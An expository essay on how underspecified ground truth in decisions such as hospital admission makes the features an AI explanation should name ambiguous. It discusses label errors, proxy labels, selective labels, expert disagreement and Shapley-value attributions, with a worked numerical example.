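# Underspecified ground truth and the choice of features in AI explanations

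## What "ground truth" and "explanation" mean in a decision

Take a hospital doctor who has to decide whether to admit a patient or send him home. The hospital's software gives her a risk score, a number computed from his records that estimates how likely he is to need a bed. Next to the score it prints two reasons: his lactate is high, and he lives alone. (Lactate is a substance in the blood, and doctors treat a high level as a possible sign of serious illness.)

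Printed reasons like these come from explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the output of machine-learning models understandable to people. The demand for them is partly legal. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites American credit-reporting law and the European Union's data protection regulation. It also lists loan applications, jail sentences and medical diagnosis among the decisions that AI systems already inform. Features are recorded properties of a case, such as a blood value or a missed payment, and an explanation usually picks out some of them as the ones that mattered. Whether it picks out the right ones depends on what the decision is supposed to get right. Computer scientists call the right answer "ground truth", but they use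 the term for several different things.

### From the field to the dataset

"Ground truth" in the sense of a fundamental truth goes back at least to an English poem of 1833. For *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) searched scientific, newspaper and intelligence archives for the technical sense. He found no certain first use, but his search led him to military reconnaissance. A January 1964 document in the CIA's online archive uses the term without comment, and a footnote in another, from February, explains it as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. The Oxford English Dictionary's first citation from remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites, dates from 1965, and NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967) records a meeting on the subject.

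In that setting the term was close to literal, since somebody went to the field and checked that what looked like corn from the air was corn. But Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had already "fallen into disfavor", partly because collection errors made some ground truth false and partly because so many variables were involved that one wondered what the truth of the situation was. He preferred "surface observations". He also noticed that the observations worth collecting depend on the purpose. A researcher who only wants to identify crop species can ignore the temperature and humidity inside the crop canopy, while one looking for plant disease with thermal sensors may find them essential.

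The computing sense followed soon after. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, mentions a dictionary citation from 1977 in which an original image serves as the ground truth. She adds that the "ground" has become a metaphor in machine learning, since people now check predictions against a dataset. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) write in *Position* that a ground truth now commonly means a dataset that people regard as holding the true values of some concept and use to train and test models. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, divides such a dataset into input data, which the algorithm processes, and output targets, which it should produce.

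People who use the term "ground truth" differ in how much truth they claim for it. In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) found three usages by talking to machine-learning experts and reading recent papers. Some writers mean the best available measure of something outside the data. Others mean the labels that labelers assigned, with no further claim about the world. A third group rejects the idea of a single correct answer and treats disagreement among labelers as information worth keeping.

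Ground truth can contain errors. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) reports that remote-sensing researchers typically treat their ground data as perfect, although it rarely is, and that the errors can make a classifier's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy. *Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (2023) describes a similar problem in biomedical data, where even trained experts make random and systematic mistakes. It argues that, past a certain point, a model that matches the experts' annotations more closely performs worse in the real world because it has begun to fit their mistakes.

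Ground truth can be hard to establish even when the labels contain no errors. Högberg and colleagues describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser classes, and a new model reached 92%. Neither set of classes corrects a mistake in the other. The right set depends on what mission planners need to know, for instance when they choose a landing site for a rover, and more careful labelling would not determine which one that is.

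Woodhouse suggests that in remote sensing "ground truth" is only a colloquial name for the accepted reference value, and the term has a similar meaning generally. Ground truth is the answer people accept as correct for a case and use to judge a prediction or decision. That answer may be well or badly founded.

### The case, the model and the reasons

When a decision comes with an explanation, "ground truth" can refer to the truth about the case, the model or the reasons for the decision. For a hospital patient scored by software, the truth about the case is whether he needed admission. The truth about the model is which features the software used to produce his score. The truth about the reasons, if there is one, is which features should count when a doctor decides whether to admit such a patient.

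The truth about the model is the easiest of these to establish, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it on altered inputs. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on an earlier test that uses artificial pictures of birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. The experimenter deletes the wings, runs the model again and takes the change in its output as the true importance of the wings. An explanation is faithful if it matches such facts about the model, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply this standard even when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

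Researchers can't delete a lactate value from a real patient's record without putting something in its place, and the substitute may produce a patient unlike any who exists. They therefore test faithfulness through indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that conclusions drawn from these measures vary across tasks and models. The thesis also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive but still be wrong about what produced the output.

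A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and Phillips and colleagues likewise distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. Suppose that high lactate and living alone really did raise the patient's score, but that he had sprinted for a bus just before the nurse drew his blood, a second sample comes back normal, and he would have been fine at home. The explanation correctly describes how the model reached its score, even though the score is wrong. The doctor may still be glad of the explanation, since she can use it to decide which test to repeat. Conversely, the patient may be gravely ill and the high score deserved, while the printed reasons are false because the score came from his age and postcode.

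It is harder to say what the truth about the reasons is. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mention a similar notion, that certain features are intrinsically responsible for the correct label through the process that generated the data. The designers of an artificial dataset wrote that process and can look it up, but no one wrote the process that generates a hospital's data.

Two doctors can agree about everything in a patient's record and everything in the software, yet disagree about the reasons for admission in a way that facts alone may not settle. One holds that a patient needs admission when his illness requires hospital treatment. For her, lactate is a reason, and living alone is at most a clue to how ill he may be. Her colleague holds that a patient needs admission when he cannot safely be looked after at home, and for him both features are reasons in their own right. A decision's target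 is the quantity or category it is meant to get right. Here the target, "needs admission", is underspecified, which means that it has several acceptable definitions that give different answers for some patients. The doctors disagree about the reasons because they disagree about what would make an admission correct, so the truth about the reasons is only a supposed truth. Researchers who score an explanation by comparing it with the features that people marked as important are measuring agreement with those people, and that agreement is only as good as the people's shared idea of the target.

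### The parts of a decision task

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a more exact way to say where the target comes in. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use it to evaluate explanations, and they describe a decision task by four parts:

- The actions are the options open to the decision-maker. The doctor can admit the patient or send him home.
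- The states are the ways the world might be. Exactly one of them holds, and the decision-maker does not know which when she chooses. Here the patient needs admission or he does not.
- The payoffs, which Guo and colleagues call utilities, attach a number to each pairing of an action with a state. Sending home a patient who needed a bed would get a low number, and admitting one who did not would cost something as well.
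- The prior probabilities give the chance of each state before the doctor has learned anything about this particular patient.

The doctor's information about the patient, including the score and the printed reasons, may then shift those probabilities. A rational decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its payoffs over the states, weighted by each state's probability.

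Guo and colleagues give the example of a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease, and the action is whether the physician does the biopsy. The payoff is 1 if the biopsy finds disease and 0 if it does not. Without a biopsy the physician never observes the state, so the payoff is a fixed value ε between 0 and 1. If p is the probability of disease, the expected payoff of a biopsy is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the physician should do one when p is greater than ε. What she learns about the patient affects this choice only through p.

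The state is the truth about the case. Guo and colleagues claim that any use of an explanation fits this scheme if someone can define a ground-truth state and the decision-maker is uncertain about it when she acts. Doubts about the payoffs are less of an obstacle, since the analyst can work with a whole class of payoff functions at once. The biopsy case meets the first condition because the tissue either has the disease or does not. In the admission case, the scheme includes "needs admission" as a state but provides no way to define it. The two doctors would therefore be solving different problems even if they wrote down the same actions and numbers.

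### Features, labels and the Shapley value

A model in machine learning is a function that takes the features of a case and returns a predicted label, often by computing a score or probability for each possible label. A doctor may have features that the model lacks, such as how the patient looked when he walked in. A label is the answer recorded for a case, and the model learns from past cases that have labels. Labels can hide past decisions. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used dataset of mushrooms labeled "edible" or "poisonous", in which the compilers cautiously labeled every mushroom of unknown edibility "poisonous". A model trained on those data learns to predict a category that includes mushrooms of unknown edibility as well as those known to be poisonous.

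Phillips and colleagues deliberately define "explanation" broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Guo and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a function of the features and the prediction, which may take the form of a rule, a similar past case or a list of importance scores. A list of importance scores is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its part in a single prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts this with a rationale, which identifies a set of important features without scoring them. In practice people often get a rationale from an attribution by keeping the few features with the highest scores. The doctor's two printed reasons are a rationale, so she cannot tell from them whether lactate mattered twice as much as living alone or ten times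 as much.

One obvious way to compute an attribution is to remove one feature at a time and measure how much the output changes. This can count the same effect twice when features interact. Suppose a lender's model adds ten points of risk only if an applicant has both missed a payment and recently changed jobs. For an applicant who has done both, removing either fact lowers the score by ten points, so the method attributes a total of twenty points to the two features when their combined effect is ten.

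The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the gains of a joint enterprise among its members, avoids this double counting. Start with no features known and add them one by one, noting how much each changes the model's expected output on arrival. Do this for every possible order, and average. Write N for the set of all d features and v(S) for the model's average output when the features in the set S have this patient's values and the rest vary as they do among patients generally. The Shapley value of feature j is then

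$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change j makes when it joins the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before j. With the lender's model and a comparison group in which nobody has missed a payment or changed jobs, each feature adds nothing when it is added first and ten points when it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of five. Shapley values always add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score.

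For one common kind of model the sum collapses. Let the model be additive, with each feature multiplied by a coefficient and the products added up:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$$

Let the features also be statistically independent, so that knowing one tells nothing about the others. Then v(S ∪ {j}) and v(S) differ only in the term for feature j, which uses the patient's own value in the one and the average value in the other. The difference is the same for every S, the fractions add up to one, and what remains is

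$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

or the coefficient times the distance of the feature from its average. A patient with average lactate gets an attribution of zero for it, however large the coefficient. Living alone, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, counts for little in a town where almost every patient lives alone.

Each quantity in this formula describes the model or the patients on record. The formula can therefore answer a question about the model, but it has no term for whether the patient needed a bed. Information about need enters earlier, through the labels used to fit the model's coefficients, and someone had to decide what those labels would record. If the truth about the case is not fully defined, what determines which features an explanation should name?

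## How the ground truth of a decision comes to be underspecified

The two doctors who disagree about "needs admission" could repeat every test and still disagree, since neither has made a mistake. An ordinary label error, such as labeling a photograph of a dog "cat", is a mistake that the labeler would admit on a second look. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks, the collections of labeled cases on which researchers compare models. The estimate came from using an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels, which people then checked. If such errors do not depend on what is being labeled, a majority vote among several labelers will usually remove them.

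An underspecified target is harder to fix. The concept may have no agreed boundary, a proxy label may have replaced the target, the outcome may become visible only after certain actions, experts may disagree, or the payoffs may be unsettled. Several of these problems can affect a single decision.

### A concept without an agreed boundary

*Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) describes a project in which volunteers and staff sorted images by how much cloud hid the subject. Under the written rules, an image was "cloudy" if there was substantial overlap with cloud and "obscured" if cloud hid the subject mostly or completely. One annotator had labeled a set of reference images. When other people labeled the images this annotator had called "cloudy", 59% of their votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". The same confusion appeared in every session and for every labeler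 with more than thirty votes on the reference images.

These votes were concentrated in the neighboring class, whereas careless clicking would have scattered them over all the classes. A majority vote here would have overturned the reference label, and nothing in the written rules shows that the majority was right and the reference annotator wrong. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* recommends choosing classes only as fine as people can agree on. Coarser classes leave fewer boundaries to dispute, but they are no use to someone who needs the finer distinction.

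### A proxy label in place of the target

Medical need has no sharp boundary either, but software that ranks patients by need must learn from recorded data. One widely used American algorithm identified patients with complex needs by predicting the cost of their care. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* summarizes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), which found that the algorithm systematically gave Black patients risk scores that were too low. Sicker patients generally cost more to treat, but spending also depends on access to care, and Black patients had less access. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

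The gap between cost and need moved one group of patients down the ranking, and this could have happened even if every recorded cost was correct. Random errors in the costs would have moved some patients up and others down. A larger database with the same gap would have reproduced the problem. An exact proxy can also hide the fact that nobody has defined the target. "Need" could mean how ill a patient is or how much the extra help would benefit them, and the sickest patients are not always the ones who would benefit most.

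*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar substitution in models of human behavior. A recommender system predicts clicks because its designers want to identify preferences, but people sometimes click mindlessly. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnosis she makes in the moment, although its designers want the one she would make on reflection.

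A right answer can be hard to define even in computer programming, where a program seems either to work or not. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks on which AI companies have tested their models. Each task describes a real problem in a piece of software, and hidden automated tests check the model's solution. Passing the tests is a proxy label for solving the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or roughly one in six of the whole set. The audit did not cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

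In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description left open. One task was to make a diagramming tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code, but the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working program that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not mention. One of these descriptions covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

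These faults remained after a screening in which three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. They cause systematic rather than random error, because a correct program with the "wrong" function name fails every time. They also give an advantage to a model that has seen the original solution in training, since it may have learned the unstated requirement. On one task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not explicitly require, and correctly identified the software version it belonged to.

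OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited that set too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The auditors tried to separate reasonable ambiguity, which a programmer can often resolve by studying the surrounding code, from true underspecification. This was difficult. A largely automated review found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. Much the same distinction applies to "needs admission", since a doctor who knows her hospital's policies and habits can resolve some of the ambiguity, though perhaps not all.

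### Outcomes that appear only after some actions

Sometimes the target is clear enough, but the records show the outcome for only some cases. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant would return for trial without committing another crime, and the court finds out only if it releases him. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive beyond criminal justice.

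Medical researchers know a version of it as verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. A biopsy is the accepted way to establish whether a man has the disease, but doctors recommend one only when his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per milliliter. Ordinary records therefore contain little evidence of whether men below the threshold have cancer. In a trial published in 2004, researchers did biopsies on 2,950 men whose PSA had never exceeded 4 and whose physical examinations had been normal. They found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%), all of whom would have been mislabeled if "no diagnosis" had been taken to mean "no cancer".

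Here the PSA level determines who gets a label, so the men with labels differ systematically from the men without. Random error would affect men with high and low PSA alike.

Even a biopsy for everybody might not settle which cancers screening should target. Only 67 of the 449 cancers were high-grade, meaning that the cells looked more abnormal and the disease was more likely to be dangerous. A doctor who wants screening to find every cancer would say that the threshold missed cancer in 15.2% of these men, while one who wants it to find only high-grade cancers would say 2.3%.

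### A causal diagram for proxy labels

Poor proxies and missing outcomes often occur together. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates their effects with a causal diagram, which shows each quantity as a point and draws an arrow from every cause to its effect. X stands for the features available to the model, and Z for whatever the human decision-maker knows and the model does not, such as how the patient looked. D is the decision, which may combine human judgment with the model's prediction. Y\* is the target, which nobody observes directly, and Y is the proxy label. Arrows run from X and Z to D and, in many tasks, from D to both Y\* and Y. Features can cause outcomes, as when smoking makes a person ill, or result from them, as when illness raises a patient's lactate.

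Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" for the systematic differences between the target and the label, and they name five sources of it. In the hospital these might look as follows:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic gap between the target and its proxy, as when the hospital records cost in place of need.
- Intervention effects arise because past decisions changed the outcomes. If doctors admitted a very ill man and cured him, his record shows a good outcome, and a model that ignores the treatment may learn that men like him are safe at home.
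- Selective labels occur because the hospital sees how a patient fares at home only if it sends him there.
- Selection bias occurs when past decisions depended on patients' characteristics. If doctors nearly always admitted people who lived alone, the records contain few such people who went home, and predictions about them will be poor.
- Confounding occurs when something outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may have admitted a patient because he looked gray, and looking gray may also have meant that he would do badly.

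Only outcome measurement error can arise when the decision has no effect on the outcome. In one experiment, for example, participants estimated the number of jelly beans in a jar, and their estimates did not change the number. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions that people make with a model's help. In 66 of them, as in the jelly bean experiment, the proxy was the target, the person had the same information as the model, and the decision did not affect the outcome.

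The framework also divides the building of a predictive model into two steps. First the developers choose a measurement model, a rule that estimates the target from what is on record:

$$\hat{Y}^{*}=F_m(X,Z_r,D,Y)$$

Here Z_r is information that the developers have but the finished model will lack, such as a patient's race where the law forbids its use. Then they train a prediction model to reproduce that estimate from whatever will be available when the software is running:

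$$\hat{Y}=F_p(X,D)$$

The developers can test the prediction model on fresh cases, but not the measurement model, because no record contains Y\*. A team that uses cost as its label has adopted a measurement model in which the target equals the proxy, even if nobody on the team has said so. Its software may predict cost almost perfectly, but the team still won't know how well it predicts need.

A child-protection agency may record whether investigators substantiated an allegation, whether someone reported the family again, and whether the child went into foster care. If a model trained on one of these outcomes also predicts the others well, that is some indirect evidence that the outcome it was trained on is a reasonable proxy.

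However, the diagram has a single point for the target, so it shows how a label can differ from a definite target. A hospital with two acceptable definitions of need would have to draw the diagram twice, with the same records but a different Y\* each time.

### Experts who disagree

Where no recorded outcome will serve as a label, developers often ask experts. Two radiologists may read the same scan differently, and Högberg and colleagues note that one radiologist may also read it differently on two occasions. To separate such cases, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapted a model that survey researchers use for unreliable answers. Suppose that annotator i labels item j on occasion t. The label is then

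$$Y_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt}$$

where μ is the item's true label and the other terms are errors. The term β comes from the item, for example a blurred image that misleads everybody. The term ρ is the annotator's own stable tendency. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D each time he sees it. The term σ is the noise of the moment, such as fatigue. Of the three, σ is the closest to random error, and it tends to average out when the same people label the same items again. A blurred image that misleads everyone will mislead them the next time too.

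This version of the model assumes one true label for everyone. Chew and colleagues also provide a version for tasks such as recognizing hate speech, in which the true label can differ between annotators, and a diagnostic for judging which version better suits a dataset. Patterns in the labels may not be enough to choose between the versions, since two groups could consistently disagree because the task has two defensible readings or because one group shares a misunderstanding.

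In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given that a man is holding a guitar on a stage, one reader may conclude that he is a musician and another may not, and each can defend the answer. Annotators explained every label they chose, and in a second round they judged whether each explanation was valid for its label. Differences that rest on valid reasons count as label variation, while a label chosen for an invalid reason counts as an error.

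Error may account for only a small part of such disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences among chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were attributed to pure annotation error. The share of error could well be higher in radiology, because preferences among chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste. Labels can also be incomplete even when people agree on them. In a hospital field study, Lebovitz and colleagues (2021) found that labels captured the "know-what" of clinical practice but not its "know-how".

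### Unsettled payoffs

While working on software for child-protection hotlines, Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) proposed the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. Guerdan and colleagues report that Green and Chen (2021) raised the same question about courts. A judge who knew exactly what each defendant would do on release would still have to weigh that behavior against the defendant's liberty. One judge might jail a man who is sure to miss his court date, while another might think jail too harsh. Researchers use the term "omitted payoffs" for considerations like this that a model's label leaves out.

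The two judges could agree on every fact and still differ about the right decision, so the ground truth is underspecified when the label is supposed to record that decision. For example, two physicians might both correctly judge that a patient's probability of disease is 0.2. Under the biopsy rule of Guo and colleagues, the physician whose ε (the value she puts on not doing a biopsy) is 0.1 would label the patient "should have a biopsy", but the one whose ε is 0.3 would not.

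Payoffs can also get into the labels without anyone noticing. The compilers labelled every mushroom of unknown edibility as poisonous, which was sensible for people who might eat them, since eating a poisonous mushroom is much worse than missing an edible one. But Högberg and colleagues point out that the dataset does not record which mushrooms these were, so a biologist who wants to predict toxicity cannot undo the choice. Checking the entries for errors would not help her, because the compilers labelled the mushrooms as they intended.

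### Whether every ground truth is constructed

Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction, in the sense that any dataset depends on decisions about instruments, categories, sources of knowledge and ways of settling disagreement, and different decisions would have produced a different dataset. They find such decisions even in data recorded by instruments. Daubar and colleagues (2022), for example, cataloged fresh impact craters on Mars and counted a crater as fresh if it was missing from one image of the site and present in a later one. A new crater would not count if no spacecraft had photographed the site before it formed. The choice between 14 and 5 classes of Martian terrain was another such decision.

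Some of these decisions have lasting effects. In the 1990s the compilers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were limited. Researchers have since trained thousands of classifiers that accept only the small format. In another case, undocumented processing of public MRI scans had made a task artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. Högberg and colleagues conclude that reliability is "situated", meaning that a model is reliable only in a given context. They propose, among other things, building several ground truths for the same problem.

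A realist, who believes that facts don't depend on what anyone records, can accept most of this. People choose the categories and instruments, but the world then determines which labels are correct. A poisonous mushroom is poisonous whatever a compiler decides. Högberg and colleagues write that the catalog probably labeled some "genuinely fresh" craters "not fresh", which makes sense only if a crater can be fresh regardless of the catalog. And the MRI model did badly on new scans because the old dataset had misrepresented something.

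They consider the objection that datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts, and answer that other choices would have led to another ground truth. That is true of the dataset, but it does not show that the facts depend on the choices. They also cite the variability of medical experts as evidence that an expert is neither an oracle nor a neutral sensor. This is a good reason not to rely on one expert, but an unreliable expert can still be responding to something real.

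The realist's reply is convincing for the age of a crater or the toxicity of a mushroom, but weaker for "needs admission", because the realist would first have to say which definition the facts must satisfy. The word "constructed" therefore covers two different situations. The correct label may exist but be undiscovered, as with a mushroom of unknown edibility, or it may depend on which classification is used. For example, a patch of Martian ground can have a correct label in each of two classifications, and no discovery about the ground would show which one to use.

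### Unknown or undefined

A ground truth is unknown if the target is clearly defined but nobody has found the answer. It is undefined if the definition does not determine an answer for the case. One way to tell them apart is to extend the Oracle Test and ask whether people would still disagree if they knew every relevant fact, not just the proxy label. The two doctors might both know that the patient would recover at home if someone checked on him twice a day, and that nobody will. One could still say that he does not need a hospital because those visits would be enough, and the other that he needs admission because nobody will make them.

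Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave an influential account of such gaps in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He listed conditions that a well-structured problem should meet. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must also be able to represent the starting point, the goal and the possible moves, and to do the necessary computation in practice. A problem that falls short on any of these conditions is ill-structured.

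Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client's wishes do not fully define the house, so the architect adds criteria as he works, based on his professional knowledge and the client's reactions. At any moment he is working on a smaller problem with a fairly clear structure. Simon saw no sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and he thought that much of the effort of solving problems goes into structuring them. On this view, defining the target is part of solving the problem, and the doctors could do some of that work by asking what help a patient must have before they count him as safe at home.

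Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were less hopeful about public policy. Their *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) called policy problems "wicked" and listed ten of their properties. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and no test can conclusively show that a solution was right. People can also explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. For example, people who blame street crime on a shortage of police will want to hire more, while those who blame a lack of opportunity will want to spend the money elsewhere.

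Child protection seems closer to Rittel and Webber's description, because people dispute what a good outcome for a family would be, and nobody can repeat a childhood to see how a different decision would have turned out. Hospital admission may be closer to Simon's, because hospitals make the decision thousands of times a year and often learn the consequences within days, so they have many chances to refine a definition.

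Philosophers disagree about whether even simple words have undefined cases. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, it eventually stops being a heap, but no single grain seems to make the difference. Epistemicists, the best known of whom is Timothy Williamson, hold that one grain does. They think the way people use "heap" gives it a sharp boundary, but that nobody can know where it is, because slightly different usage would have moved it without anyone noticing. If they are right, "needs admission" is true or false of every patient, and its ground truth can be unknown but never undefined. Epistemicism keeps the ordinary rules of logic, but its critics doubt that loose and inconsistent usage could determine exactly one of the many possible boundaries.

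Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), say instead that a vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise without misusing it. A claim is true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false. Suppose that the two doctors' definitions are the only acceptable sharpenings of "needs admission". A man in septic shock who lives alone needs admission on both definitions, so it is true that he needs admission. A young man with a sprained wrist who lives with his parents needs it on neither, so the claim is false of him. If a frail man with a mild infection and nobody at home needs admission on only one definition, the claim is neither true nor false of him.

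"He needs admission or he does not" still counts as true of the frail man because it is true on every sharpening, even though neither half is true on all of them. Some critics find that hard to accept. Others object that "acceptable sharpening" is itself vague.

The probability that a patient needs admission means different things on the two views. For an epistemicist, it can be the chance that the patient falls on one side of a hidden boundary. For a supervaluationist, there is a separate probability for each sharpening. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.8. Their average, 0.5, would make sense as a probability if one sharpening were the correct one, but on this view neither is. The supervaluationist seems to have the better account of the two doctors, who disagree about which considerations count as well as where to draw the boundary. It is hard to believe that English usage already determines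 which of them is right. But the dispute matters less to someone building a dataset than it may seem to, because an unknowable boundary is as useless for labeling as a nonexistent one.

### What more data can cure

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that people who build risk scores should use all the data they can get, since unhelpful additions will do no harm. Högberg and colleagues reject a similar proposal, that more or better data could remove the contingency of ground truths. Whether they are right depends on why the ground truth is incomplete.

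Data can help most with outcomes that are observed only after certain actions, provided that somebody takes those actions in cases where they are not usually taken. The trial that did biopsies on men with low PSA provided outcomes that would be missing from any number of ordinary records. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, so researchers look for indirect methods, such as using differences in how often judges release people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for data that come from the same decision system that people want to improve. Such methods can support estimates about groups, but they cannot show what a particular man would have done if he had not been in jail. Philosophers dispute whether there is always a fact about that.

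If a proxy is poor, collecting more records of the same kind does not help, but measuring something else may. A hospital could assess how ill its patients are instead of relying on how much their care costs. This works only to the extent that the hospital has decided what it wants to measure.

Experts disagree partly because they make errors and partly because the ground truth is underspecified. Averaging repeated labels can reduce random variation in their judgments, and training can correct some misunderstandings. But if a hospital asked a hundred doctors to define "needs admission" and sixty chose the same definition, the hospital would learn which definition most of them prefer, but this would not show that the other forty were mistaken.

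Extra labels help even less when a concept has no agreed boundary. In the project with the cloudy images, models trained on a quarter of the labels came within 2.8 percentage points of the exact accuracy of models trained on the full set. Adding labels often brings diminishing returns even when the labels are clean, so this result does not prove that the unclear boundary was the cause. But the labelers could not have learned where "cloudy" ends from the additional labels.

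Payoffs depend on judgment as well as data. A hospital can measure how many of the patients it sends home come to harm and what each bed costs, but someone has to decide how many unnecessary admissions it should accept to prevent one death. A hospital with fewer beds might reasonably choose a different number.

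## Why an underspecified target leaves the relevant features ambiguous

However many records a hospital collects, its doctors may still have more than one acceptable definition of "needs admission". The reasons for admitting a patient are then ambiguous too. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A feature is relevant only to some target.
2. The target has several acceptable definitions.
3. These definitions rank the features differently.

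Each definition of the target therefore has its own correct list of relevant features, and someone who knows only that the decision is about admission cannot tell which list to use. This ambiguity can arise even when the model works correctly and the explanation is accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### The admission case in numbers

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have high lactate, half live alone, and the two features are independent. Write L = 1 for high lactate and A = 1 for living alone, with 0 otherwise. The doctor who ties admission to illness proposes to record whether each patient entered intensive care or died within 48 hours of arriving. Her colleague, who asks whether patients can manage at home, proposes to record whether they went home and came back within 7 days. (A patient who goes straight to intensive care has not come back.) Let the true probabilities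 of the two outcomes be

$$p_1=0.05+0.30L$$

$$p_2=0.10+0.05L+0.25A$$

Suppose the hospital has a perfect model for each outcome that returns exactly these probabilities. Both models are additive and the features are independent, so each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For a patient who has high lactate and lives alone, that difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each feature.

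| | Intensive care or death within 48 hours | Return within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| This patient's probability | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average probability | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of lactate | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Shapley value of living alone | 0 | 0.125 |

Both models put him 0.15 above the average, but they divide the 0.15 differently. In the first, lactate accounts for all of it. In the second, living alone accounts for five times as much as lactate. Both models are right about the outcome they predict, and both explanations are faithful.

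Few hospitals would ignore either outcome, so suppose that the doctors compromise. They give the first outcome a weight w between 0 and 1, give the second the remaining 1 − w, and define a patient's need as w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂. This is no longer the probability of any one event. It is closer to a payoff, with w expressing how much intensive care or death should count against a return. The Shapley values of a weighted sum are the weighted sums of the Shapley values, so for the same patient

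$$\phi_L=0.15w+0.025(1-w)=0.025+0.125w$$

$$\phi_A=0.125(1-w)$$

Lactate ranks first only when w is greater than 0.4. At exactly 0.4 each feature gets 0.075.

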